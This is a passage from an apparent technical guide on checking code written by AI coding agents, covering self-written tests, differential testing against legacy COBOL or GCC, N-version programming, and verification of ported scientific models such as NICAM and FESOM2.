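- If the program follows the rule but the manager objects, either the program has an old bug or the manager doesn't know about the exemption. The owner of the business process has to decide.

There can be too many rules to confirm easily. *From Code to Requirements* (2026) reports that agents extracted 1,612 business rules from one company's systems. At five minutes each, confirming them all would take about 134 hours. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) warns that a fluent summary of COBOL code can completely misinterpret the business logic. It uses agreement between several models to decide which summaries need expert review.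 This saves time, but models can agree because they make the same mistake, so users should also check a random sample of the rules the models agree on. They should also watch for rules that are too strict or that describe the program's internal workings, both of which *CodeSpecBench* (2026) found in model-written specifications. For example, a draft rule might require records to be read in the same order as in the old program when only the totals matter.

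Teams can use the list and the old program together. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), agents moved software from Visual Basic 6, an old Microsoft language, to C#. A reviewer looked in the new code for each rule catalogued from the old code, then ran both versions and compared the resulting databases.

### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

A coding agent usually offers its own tests as evidence, but they can repeat its misreading of the task, as happened with the payroll task. In an example from *VerifierBench* (2026), the model Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a program that wrongly rejected certain commands when they left out an optional setting. The program passed all the model's own tests because every valid command in them included the setting, but it rejected four of nine valid cases in the hidden tests.

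In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They collected the models' wrong solutions to Python exercises and had the same models write tests for them. A test counted as catching a fault only if it failed on the wrong solution and passed on the correct one. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone caught about 25%.

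The number of tests doesn't explain the difference, and neither does coverage, since both sets of tests ran more than 95% of the code's lines on average. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't help when they could see the code. Both detection rates would probably be higher for ordinary mistakes, because the researchers chose faults that were hard to detect. Still, the tests written in a new conversation missed three quarters of these faults.

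A new conversation also can't help if the task description is wrong. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a false statement to programming tasks. The share of model-written tests that could have exposed it fell by 10 to 19 percentage points in three older, fairly small models. A wrong rule in a recovered specification could likewise lead to the same mistake in the code and its tests, which is a good reason to have users confirm the rules before the agent starts.

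A model can catch far more faults in code when it has the full specification. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had one model test 30 faulty programs. It caught 2 of the faults with only a short task description and a request to plan its tests, 27 with the full specification as a paragraph, and all 30 with one test for each rule. The comparison favours the specification because the researchers deliberately left special cases out of the short description. The specification made no difference on tasks where the difficulty lay in the algorithm. But a bank's undocumented rules are the kind of special case that a short description omits.

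Current agents have the same weakness. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) examined 55,487 pieces of work that ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had submitted as finished. Hidden tests found that 8.6% of all submissions were wrong, compared with 8.3% of those that had passed the agent's own tests. A reviewer can therefore learn almost nothing from a pass about which submissions are wrong, although the agents' tests may well have helped them fix mistakes before submitting.

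Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, found much the same on harder tasks. Work that passed the agent's final test also passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% for all work. They examined 60 failures in which the agent had tested every requirement and its tests had passed. In 34 of them, the specification explicitly stated the behaviour that the agent got wrong. Both studies used common languages, so agents may misjudge their work more often in rare ones.

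Using a different model to write the tests may help less than a team hopes. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that models' errors cluster more tightly than people's. It is safer to let a model choose the inputs and write the test code but take the expected outputs from elsewhere, such as the old program, the Python version or a case a user has confirmed.

The agent can then use the results to correct its work. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, agents that were told only that their work had failed repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes in one attempt. When they were also told which test had failed, they repaired between a quarter and a half. The team should still withhold some tests from the agent, as it would for a benchmark.

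## Comparing the code with another version of the program

A team with a working old program can use it for differential testing, which means running two versions of a program on the same inputs and investigating every difference in their outputs. Computers can run the versions and compare the outputs, so a person only has to look at the inputs on which the versions disagree.

McKeeman (1998) described the method in *Differential Testing for Software*, after several years of testing compilers at the computer maker Digital. Nobody could work out by hand what huge numbers of random programs should print. But several C compilers existed, so the team gave each program to all of them. If one result differed from the rest, the team had probably found a bug. McKeeman also recommended the method for replacing an old program with a new one that must behave identically.

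### The steps

A bank whose agent has translated a COBOL program into Java could proceed as follows:

1. Build both versions so that they can run on the same data. The team replaces the databases and other programs that the code calls with mocks, stand-ins that give both versions the same replies.
2. Generate inputs, such as files of accounts and transactions.
3. Run both versions from the same starting state, with the same date.
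4. Normalise the outputs by removing differences that don't matter, such as the time of the run.
5. Compare everything that remains, including any files and database records that the programs changed.
6. Shrink each input that produced a difference to the smallest one that still does.
7. Decide which version is wrong. Then fix it, or record the difference as intended.

Some differences are false alarms because the input has no single right output. The C standard leaves the result of some operations undefined, so two correct compilers can produce different results. A COBOL program that reads a field before storing anything in it can cause the same problem. The team has to exclude such cases from the inputs or it will waste time on them.

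Shrinking the test inputs makes the remaining differences easier to understand. McKeeman's software deleted a statement or changed a constant to 1, ran the test again, and kept the change if the problem was still there. Test programs of 500 to 600 lines typically shrank to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations. An overnight file of 50,000 accounts might similarly shrink to one account, which a clerk can check with a calculator. A single fault can also cause thousands of differences, so fixing it and rerunning the tests before examining the other differences saves time.

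A difference between two versions doesn't show which one is wrong, so the team needs outside information to decide. With three or more versions, the team can start by suspecting the one that differs from the rest. In a migration, the team usually presumes that the old program is right and asks the owner of the business process about anything that looks strange.

### A difference of one cent

For example, the interest program from the previous section calculates interest at 5% for 30 days of a 360-day year, which is the balance divided by 240. The COBOL version drops any fraction of a cent. Suppose the agent's Java version rounds to the nearest cent instead, as many programmers would expect.

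| Balance | Exact interest | COBOL version | Java version |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| $10,001 | $41.6708… | $41.67 | $41.67 |
| $10,000 | $41.6666… | $41.66 | $41.67 |

The versions disagree whenever the exact interest ends in half a cent or more, which happens for half of all balances. A test of ten random balances would miss the fault only about one time in 1,000. But a hand-made test file with balances of $1,200, $6,000 and $12,000 would always miss it, because the interest on each is a whole number of dollars.

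If the accounts department wants to keep the old behaviour, the agent can change the Java rounding mode to `DOWN`. If the bank would rather pay the extra cent, the team can record that as an intended difference. It might be tempted to ignore all differences of one cent, but that would hide other faults of the same size. With a million accounts, half of them a cent out, the error comes to $5,000 a month. (Scientific programs do need a tolerance, which the next section covers.)

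Other rounding faults are much harder to find. Suppose the COBOL version does round, and rounds exact half-cents up, while the Java version uses `HALF_EVEN`, which rounds exact half-cents to the nearest even cent. The versions would disagree on only one balance in 480. For example, a balance of $9,999.60 earns exactly $41.665, so the COBOL version pays $41.67 and the Java version pays $41.66. Testing 100 random balances would have about a 19% chance of revealing the fault, and the team would need to test about 1,440 for a 95% chance. Someone who knows that the two languages round differently could immediately choose a balance that reveals the fault.

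### Reaching branches that no test has run

A branch is one of the possible outcomes of a decision in the code, such as whether an account is suspended. If no input leads both versions into a branch, the comparison doesn't test that branch. Recordings of real use mostly cover common cases, so the team has to generate inputs for the others.

McKeeman distinguished seven levels of test input for a C compiler, from random characters to valid programs that resemble real ones. Random characters rarely got past the compiler's first stage. Similarly, a bank's program would reject a file of random characters at once, while valid accounts in unusual combinations would reach the calculations. The lower levels are still useful for testing error handling. Settings are also inputs. When McKeeman's team first tried random compiler settings, the first test exposed a compiler that couldn't compile its own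 header files. The settings of the bank's program include run dates and job options, so its tests should cover leap days and the end of the tax year.

Testing every combination of values is usually impossible. Ten fields with four possible values each give more than a million combinations. Pairwise testing covers every pair of values from different fields in at least one test, which takes only a few dozen tests here. It works well when a branch depends on two fields, such as the account type and the sign of the balance, but it can miss a branch that depends on three.

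Lingamneni and other engineers at American Express combined several such techniques in the Locksmith Loop, published in July 2026. A conversion program that contains no language model translates COBOL into Java. Both versions then run with mocks on ordinary computers instead of the mainframe, and the loop alternates between two phases.

In the first phase, six search methods look for inputs and mock replies that reach new branches. One covers every pair of values, another picks inputs as different as possible from earlier ones, and a third learns which values tend to reach new branches. All six stopped finding new branches at totals within two or three of each other, so probably no input the test setup allowed could reach the rest.

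In the second phase, an AI agent proposes a change that opens a blocked path, and the software applies it to both versions. The change might override the status that a file returns, or call a blocked piece of code directly. The software keeps the change only if it adds coverage and the versions still match in the parts of the code they enter, the requests they send to outside systems and their final values. The search then resumes from the newly opened code. If the versions differ, the agent can also correct the conversion program.

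The team tried the loop on three programs. It covered 96.8% of the branches in a 430-line program, 74.0% in a 924-line one and 91.90% in an internal program of 4,114 lines. In the internal program, the search alone reached 110 of the 142 paragraphs (COBOL's named blocks of code), and the changes let it reach another 25. The Java version matched the COBOL version in all 166 test cases, but the agent corrected the conversion program during the experiment, so this result doesn't measure the original translation's error rate. A match on a forced path is also weaker evidence than a match on an ordinary one, because the code might have run with values that would never occur there in real use.

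A follow-up from the same company avoided forced paths. Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*, tested a program of 33,429 lines. Their agent worked backwards from a branch to find starting values and replies from outside the program that would lead to it, then ran the whole COBOL program to confirm that they did. This produced 849 test cases that covered 78.1% of the branches. The first 50 cases covered 47.8%, while the last 449 added less than ten percentage points. After the team fixed 61 defects in the Java, both versions agreed on every case. Comparing them on all 849 took about 12 minutes.

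The researchers then planted 450 faults in the Java version, and the comparison caught 47.6% of them. Wherever the tests ran the affected code, they caught every deleted write to a file and every deleted call to a paragraph. But they caught none of the 45 rounding or precision faults, even though they ran the affected line for 35 of them. The tests rarely included values near a boundary, such as the $9,999.60 above.

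Coverage is therefore better for finding untested code than for deciding when to stop testing. A team should add values on either side of every limit it knows about, such as a rounding point, a tax threshold or the largest number that fits in a field. It should also include inputs the program should reject, since Ferenczi and colleagues kept only runs that ended successfully. They also didn't compare the contents of every output file, so they could have missed wrong values in the rest.

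### An AI-written compiler with GCC as the reference

Differential testing has its longest record with compilers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. In three years, they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. *Random testing of open source C compilers* (Yang, 2014) gives a later total of more than 450 bugs in GCC and LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Csmith's programs hardly increased the coverage of either compiler's existing tests, but they found bugs in code that those tests had already run.

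In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini used GCC as the reference for a compiler written entirely by AI. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks for just under $20,000. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed. The compiler could build Linux 6.9 for three types of processor.

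At first, each agent worked on a different failing test. This stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because compiling it was a single task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work. Carlini therefore had a script compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If not, the script moved some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the fault. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files at the same time. Some files failed only in combination with another, and finding those pairs took a further search.

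A bank could use the same technique if its old and new modules can call each other. It would run the old system with one module at a time replaced by its Java version, so that any difference could be traced to that module.

The project stalled where GCC's output was less useful as a guide. The new compiler's programs were correct in many cases but ran slower than GCC's, even when GCC's optimisations were all switched off. The first stage of starting Linux on a PC needs 16-bit code of at most 32 kilobytes, and the agents couldn't get theirs below 60, so the compiler calls GCC for that part. New features and fixes also kept breaking what already worked. Carlini added automatic tests to stop this, but it was still a problem near the end of the project.

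The compiler passed 99% of most standard test suites, but in early tests it miscompiled 14 of 101 random programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by YARPGen. Regehr (2026), whose research group created both tools, shrank the failing programs and gave them to OpenAI's Codex agent so that it could fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 further tests with each tool found no miscompilation.

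Regehr isn't a Rust programmer and didn't try to understand the compiler, but knowing what a valid test looks like was still important. One badly shrunk program had no defined result, and Codex went wrong when it tried to make the compiler handle it. Regehr noticed and discarded the work.

When n random tests find no failure, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. For 200,000 tests, that is about one program in 67,000. But the limit applies only to programs like those the tool generates. The 2011 version of Csmith, for example, produced no text strings or decimal fractions. Regehr expects the compiler to have more bugs in areas that neither tool tests.

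Writing a test generator used to take great effort. Csmith, for example, has about 40,000 lines of code. Models can now do much of this work. Lebar (2026), in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, had models write a generator for ptxas, Nvidia's low-level compiler, and never read the generator's code. In three days it found 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, and about 80 after another week, though some probably had the same cause. The models chose which instructions to test, shrank the failing programs and altered the generator so that it wouldn't keep finding the same bug. Lebar is an experienced compiler engineer, so a beginner might not have done as well. But a team with no one to write a generator can now reasonably ask an agent for one.

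### When there is no old program

A new program has no earlier version to compare it with, but a team can ask several agents to write it from the same specification and compare the results. N-version programming, which dates from 1978, goes further by running all the versions in daily use and taking the majority's result when their outputs differ. The cost of writing a program several times largely confined the method to safety-critical systems, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes, but coding agents have made extra versions cheap.

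The benefit depends on the versions failing on different inputs. Suppose two versions are each wrong on 5% of inputs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 5% × 5% = 0.25% of inputs. If half of each version's errors are shared, both are wrong on about 2.5%, ten times as many. The comparison misses these errors if both versions give the same wrong answer. The pair with shared errors also looks more reliable, because the team sees fewer differences. Exactly one version is wrong on about 5% of inputs, compared with 9.5% for the independent pair.

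In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether errors in separately written programs are independent. They had 27 students at two universities each write the same program, which decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 that Shape of Code calculates for independent errors. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

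The students had made some of the same mistakes without talking to each other. For instance, four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification had caused the shared mistakes. Some parts of the problem were probably hard for everyone.

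Programs written by coding agents also tend to fail on the same inputs in this task. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their errors were independent. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. It occurred in all three languages and with several agents. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

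Ron and colleagues still recommend voting. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a group of three on 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the average would have been about 173. Voting removes such a program's errors because the other two programs outvote it, but it can't remove an error that two of the three share. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. None of the accepted programs that Codex wrote failed, so any one of them would have done better than many of the groups, though a team without a reference couldn't have known this in advance.

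Models also share errors outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random picks. More accurate models shared more of their errors. After accounting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies, so switching to another vendor may not help much.

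*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in another field. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. These rates don't carry over directly to code, because a program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer can. But the circle mistake shows that models can also use the same wrong method when they write code.

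C compilers are an encouraging exception. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result for a Csmith program. They suggest this is because most compiler bugs occur in an internal form of the code that differs between compilers. Versions may therefore need different designs, not just different authors, to fail differently. For a new payroll program, a person could write a simple Python calculation directly from the contracts to compare with the agent's Java. For numerical work, the second version could use a different algorithm.

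If agents have to write all the versions, the team should treat agreement between the versions as weak evidence. Disagreements are more useful because each one gives the expert a specific question to answer. Some of the failures that Ron and colleagues examined occurred because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle, which someone could have clarified once for every version.

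### Old bugs, intended changes, speed and security

When an old program is the reference, new code that reproduces its bugs passes the comparison. Lingamneni accepts this as the right result for a migration, because otherwise the people who maintain the new code would have to investigate every change in behaviour. Some old errors have also become part of how the business works.

Deliberate improvements look like failures in the comparison. If the bank switches from a 360-day year to a 365-day year during the migration, nearly every account will differ, and a real fault could easily go unnoticed among the differences. It is safer to translate the program first, confirm that the versions match and only then change the rules. If both have to happen together, the team can predict the effect of the change and check the results against that prediction. In this example, the new interest should equal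 the old interest times 360/365, to within two cents.

Once the bank has accepted the new program, that version becomes the reference for the next change. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) reports that Google uses differential testing in this way because individual test cases no longer cover its increasingly complex systems well enough. A reviewer who can't read the code can still check whether the requested change explains each difference in output.

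Comparing outputs also doesn't measure speed. A Java program might calculate every balance correctly but take ten hours to run a job that has to finish overnight. The team should time both versions on a full day's data, since the problem may not show up with small test files.

Security faults are harder to expose because they often appear only with inputs that no ordinary user would enter. Suppose the Java version builds a database query by pasting in a customer's name. It would match the COBOL version for every real customer, but an attacker could enter a "name" that contains database commands. The Java version might also write account numbers to a log file that too many employees can read, which a comparison of balances would not show. The bank therefore needs a separate security review, which a Java specialist can do without knowing COBOL.

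## Checking scientific code when the exact answer is unknown

Scientists can rarely require a new version of a program to match the old one exactly, as a bank can. Computers round numbers, so two correct versions can give slightly different results, and some simulations turn slight differences into large ones. Often nobody knows the true answer either. Scientists therefore combine several weaker checks, each of which misses some kinds of fault.

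### Why correct versions disagree

Most scientific programs store numbers to about 16 significant digits and round after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. A computer that adds 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gets 0.6000000000000001. If it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1, it gets 0.6.

Different compilers and chips add numbers in different orders. In *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model*, Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to port the ocean and sea-ice model FESOM2 from Fortran to a version that also runs on graphics chips (GPUs). The GPU results differed slightly from those of an ordinary processor because the GPU adds long lists of numbers in a different order and handles some operations, including exponentials and logarithms, differently.

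In a chaotic model, such as one of the atmosphere, these differences grow. Suppose a difference doubles every six hours. After 50 doublings, or 12.5 days, it is about 10¹⁵ times as large, so a change in the sixteenth digit has become a change in the first. Two correct versions would then predict different weather for the same day, so comparing them point by point would not be useful.

Some scientific programs are not chaotic. For example, users of GAMESS, a quantum chemistry package that calculates the energy of a molecule, expect to reproduce the published test results to the last printed digit.

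### Testing one routine with recorded data

The easiest check is differential testing of one routine at a time. The team records the values that enter and leave a routine in the old program, then runs the new version on the same inputs and compares the outputs. Because each version runs only once from identical inputs, chaos doesn't have time to amplify small differences between them.

The team still needs a tolerance, the largest difference that counts as agreement. There are two ways to measure the difference:

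absolute error = |new value − reference value|

relative error = absolute error / |reference value|

Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro (2026) describe a port of NICAM, a global atmosphere model, in *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent*. They accepted a value if its relative error was at most 10⁻¹³ or its absolute error was at most 10⁻¹². For an air pressure of 100,000 pascals, the relative limit allows a difference of 0.00000001 pascals. A single rounding causes a relative error of at most about 10⁻¹⁶, so the limit allows for many roundings. Many results agreed to about 10⁻¹⁵.

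The absolute limit is for values near zero, where even a harmless difference produces a huge relative error. But it has to suit the quantity. If a trace gas has a concentration of 10⁻¹³, a routine could return zero and still pass a limit of 10⁻¹², so it is safer to set a separate absolute limit for each quantity.

A team can choose a tolerance by compiling the old program with two trusted sets of compiler options, running the same test on both and setting the tolerance slightly above the difference between the results. Some routines need a looser tolerance because they subtract nearly equal numbers. If two numbers agree in their first 12 digits, their difference has only about four reliable digits. Ren and colleagues documented such exceptions and applied the strict tolerance to the routines that used the results. The team should have a reason like this before it loosens a tolerance, because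 otherwise it may be accepting the agent's mistake.

Sometimes a team can check code without a tolerance. Koldunov and colleagues had the agent translate FESOM2 first into plain C and then into C++ with Kokkos, a library that lets the same code run on ordinary processors and on GPUs from different makers. The C version had to match the Fortran only statistically. But the C and Kokkos versions could use the same compiler, so on an ordinary processor they had to agree in every bit, and they did for a full simulated year. The C version of each routine also stayed alongside the rewritten one, so a single mistyped coefficient would show up as a difference.

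A test that uses recorded data doesn't check the code that normally produces its inputs. The recordings may also leave out unusual cases, such as a grid cell with no ice.

### Conserved quantities and physical limits

Many physical systems conserve something, such as mass, energy or electric charge. If a metal rod has perfectly insulated ends, heat can move along it but the total amount can't change. A program that divides the rod into cells should subtract from one cell exactly what it adds to the next. If the agent leaves out the last cell, the total drifts. In an open system, such as the atmosphere, the team instead checks that the change in stored energy equals the energy that came in minus the energy that went out.

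A conservation check needs no reference program and covers many routines at once. Sadr, Lanti and colleagues (2026) describe in *ORB5X* an AI-assisted port of a program that simulates plasma in fusion reactors. They consider conservation checks stronger than tests of isolated routines, because the energy balance holds only if the particles' motion, the fields, the communication between processors and the output are all correct.

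A program can conserve energy and still be wrong. If heat moves along the rod twice as fast as it should, the total energy stays the same. Some programs rescale their totals after every step, which makes the check worthless. Others conserve energy only approximately, so someone has to know how much drift is normal for the method.

Physical limits are even easier to check. The FESOM2 team added a one-line test for every quantity with a known range, which printed a warning when a value fell outside that range. This revealed a field that the agent had created but never calculated, so it stayed at zero. Comparison with the Fortran didn't reveal the mistake, because the Fortran field was also empty at that stage of the run. A range check can't detect a wrong value that is physically possible.

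### Comparing related runs

A team without a reference can also run the new program twice, changing the input the second time, and check that the output changes as it should. The rule linking the two changes is called a metamorphic relation. For example, moving an isolated storm 100 kilometres east on a uniform, featureless grid should move the whole result 100 kilometres east. In a linear model, doubling the heat source should double the warming it causes. Changing the units of the input should change only the units of the output.

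One useful check for a large simulation is to change the number of processors sharing the work, which should not change the result apart from rounding. Each processor handles one part of the map and keeps a copy of its neighbours' edge points, known as a halo. In FESOM2, the agent sometimes wrote loops that updated a processor's own points but left old values in the halo. The error appeared only with some numbers of processors, so a test on one processor would have missed it.

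Another relation is that when an agent adds a feature, the program should reproduce its previous output exactly with that feature switched off. The FESOM2 team used this check to confirm that new physics had no effect until someone turned it on.

Metamorphic tests miss any mistake that affects both runs in the same way. If the agent makes gravity 1% too strong, the storm still moves 100 kilometres east. The relation also has to hold for the program, not just the physics. Rotating a problem by 90 degrees on a square grid should rotate the answer almost exactly. But rotating it by 37 degrees changes how it fits the grid, so the results will differ even if the code is right.

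### Choosing the answer first

The method of manufactured solutions gives a team an exact answer to compare with the program's output. The team chooses an answer, works out which input would produce it, and runs the program on that input. The chosen answer doesn't have to be physically realistic.

Take a rod of length 1 whose ends stay at temperature zero. Its temperature u depends on position x and time t:

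∂u/∂t = k ∂²u/∂x² + s

Here k is how easily heat spreads, and s is the heat added at each point. Suppose the team chooses the answer u = e⁻ᵗ sin(πx). Its rate of change over time is −u, and its second derivative along the rod is −π²u. Putting both into the equation gives the heat source that would produce this answer:

s = −u + kπ²u = (kπ² − 1) e⁻ᵗ sin(πx)

The team gives the program this source and the starting temperature sin(πx), then compares the result with the chosen u. The two won't match exactly, because the program calculates the temperature only at certain points. What matters is how quickly the error shrinks when the points are closer together. For a method of order p, the error is roughly proportional to the grid spacing raised to the power p, so

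p = log₂(error on the coarse grid / error on a grid with half the spacing)

If halving the spacing cuts the error from 0.004 to 0.001, the ratio is 4 and the method is second order. If the error falls only to 0.002, the ratio is 2 and the method is behaving as first order. If it was supposed to be second order, the code has a bug.

| Grid spacing | Error, correct second-order code | Error, scheme coded wrongly | Error, wrong value of k |
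|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0040 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| Half | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 0.0033 |
| Quarter | 0.00025 | 0.0010 | 0.0031 |
| What happens to the error | Falls to a quarter each time | Halves each time | Stops falling |

In this invented example, all three programs have the same error on the original grid, so a single run would not be enough to distinguish them. The second program might use a less accurate formula at the ends of the rod. The third solves a slightly different equation, so a finer grid brings it closer to the wrong answer.

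Before blaming the code, the team should rule out problems with the test. The grid may be too coarse for the formula to apply, or so fine that rounding error dominates. The time step also causes errors, so if the program is first order in time, the team has to cut the time step to a quarter whenever it halves the grid spacing.

This test requires some mathematics and a program that accepts an extra source term. It checks the code against the equations without needing an old program, but it can't show that the equations are right for the problem. It also tests only the terms that are nonzero for the chosen answer, so an answer that varies from east to west but not from north to south would not reveal a mistake in the north–south terms. Smooth formulas also fit badly with abrupt processes, such as a cloud starting to rain, so the method is better suited to a model's fluid flow than to its cloud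 physics.

Statistical programs can be checked with a similar test, called simulation-based calibration. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by OpenAI and academic partners (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues), describes its use on a rewrite of bayesm, a package that estimates quantities such as customers' preferences. The package produces many plausible values, called draws, for each unknown quantity. To test it, researchers pick a true value at random, simulate data from it, run the program on the data and note where the true value ranks among the draws. Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common. With 99 draws, the true value should be among the lowest ten ranks about 10% of the time.

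Agents had given bayesm a new method of generating draws. Its average results agreed with those of an established method, but the ranks for one quantity were lopsided, which exposed a mistake in how the program moved from one draw to the next. The comparison of averages had missed the mistake because it didn't include that quantity. After the fix, the ranks were evenly spread. The final checks took 500 to 1,000 repetitions for each model, which would take too long for a program that runs for days.

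### Comparing groups of simulations

For a chaotic model, the one of these checks that takes the most computing time is an ensemble, a group of runs that start from almost identical conditions. The spread among the old model's runs shows how much the results vary through chaos alone. If the new model's runs fall outside that spread, the port has probably changed the model's behaviour.

Baker and colleagues introduced a test of this kind in 2015 for the Community Earth System Model (CESM). As Ren and colleagues explain, it compares new simulations with an accepted reference ensemble. The test uses principal component analysis, which reduces quantities that vary together to a smaller set of uncorrelated combinations, and has a formal rule for acceptance. A later version needs only nine time steps.

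Ren and colleagues used a simpler score for each quantity in each run:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Here x is the value from the run, and the mean and standard deviation come from the old model's ensemble. Suppose average rainfall in the old ensemble is 2.90 mm a day, with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm. A new run with 2.97 mm has a z of 3.5, which would be very unusual by chance. But about 5% of normally distributed scores fall outside ±2, so a few such scores among dozens of quantities are no cause for concern.

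An ensemble can't reveal a fault whose effect is small compared with the natural spread. It also can't reveal a fault that affects only quantities the team doesn't record, or one that appears only after the runs end.

### The NICAM port

Ren and colleagues combined several of these checks. NICAM has been in development for more than 20 years, and the team wanted a version that would run on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs. Claude Code, mostly with the Fable 5 model, analysed about 140,000 lines of Fortran and wrote about 35,000 lines of C++/Kokkos. The new code is shorter partly because Kokkos expresses loops more compactly and partly because the agent left out options that the chosen configuration doesn't use. The port rejects those options if someone selects them.

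The agent first studied the Fortran and proposed a plan, which the researchers approved. The agent started with the movement of dry air, then added seven physics packages, including clouds, radiation, turbulence and the land surface. For each part, it wrote the code, compared its output with data recorded from the Fortran, and reran all the earlier tests. A person then reviewed the results and the code's structure.

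At each milestone, the researchers also compared a run of 30 or 60 time steps with the Fortran. Each step represents 30 seconds, so the runs covered at most half an hour of weather, which is too short for chaos to obscure the comparison but long enough for the parts of the model to affect each other.

After the physics packages had passed their tests, the energy budget in one of these runs showed a consistent error in the infrared radiation reaching the surface. The tests had supplied the routines with the surface temperature from the Fortran recordings, but in a full run the port had to reconstruct that temperature at startup. The agent had never translated the code for doing so, and tests of the existing routines could not have found the omission.

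For the final check, the team ran both versions from the same 100 starting states, each with different random temperature changes of at most 10⁻¹⁰ degrees. The runs lasted ten model days, and the team compared 59 quantities, averaged or otherwise summarised over the last five days. They scored each Fortran run against the other 99 so that it didn't influence its own reference.

In both ensembles, 95.3% of the 5,900 scores were within ±2. This overall percentage could hide a serious fault in a single quantity. If a fault shifted one of the 59 quantities by a full standard deviation, about 84% of its scores would still be within ±2, and the overall percentage would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. The distributions for each quantity are therefore better evidence, and they also overlapped substantially. The researchers did not set a formal pass mark.

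The result is good evidence that the port reproduces NICAM's average behaviour over ten days in the tested configuration. It doesn't rule out a slow drift that would matter in a simulation of several years. The recorded data also covered few unusual cases, as the researchers acknowledge.

The work would have cost about $5,589 at the model's list prices, including the analysis and plots. The researchers didn't record their hours, but they sent the agent 797 instructions over 23 active days. More than half came after the porting stage, during review and verification. Reviewing the code took longer than generating it and, along with the subscription's usage limits, slowed the project. The port ran 1.71 times as fast as the Fortran on the same GPU.

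### Ocean, plasma and chemistry codes

Teams working on three other programs chose different checks. In *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization*, Shen, Sosonkina and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code to move part of GAMESS from Fortran 77 to Fortran 2008. They could require the strictest agreement because the language stayed almost the same and they forbade the agents to reorder any arithmetic.

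| Program | Original code | Main check | Human involvement | A mistake and what missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICAM (atmosphere) | About 140,000 lines | Recorded data, short runs and two 100-run ensembles | 797 instructions over 23 days | Missing surface-temperature code; routine tests |
| FESOM2 (ocean and sea ice) | About 74,000 lines | Five-year statistics against Fortran, then an exact match between C and Kokkos | Experts directed the work; code changes on 10 days for C and 7 for Kokkos | A constant of 10⁻⁹ instead of 0.1; short runs |
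| ORB5X (plasma) | A complete simulation program | Output files from full runs | A developer reviewed each change | Array positions off by one; the compiler |
| GAMESS (quantum chemistry) | 56,448 lines, part of a much larger package | Every printed digit of the energies in 51 tests | People wrote no code but approved commands and each merge | Wrong number type; 10,000 random trials |

The constant that was wrong in FESOM2 is one that helps keep the simulation stable. The error had a negligible effect with the time step used for quick tests, but with the normal time step, the central Arctic became unstable after about 110 model days. A ten-day ensemble like NICAM's would probably have missed this. Koldunov and colleagues now recommend testing with the real settings for one to two model years.

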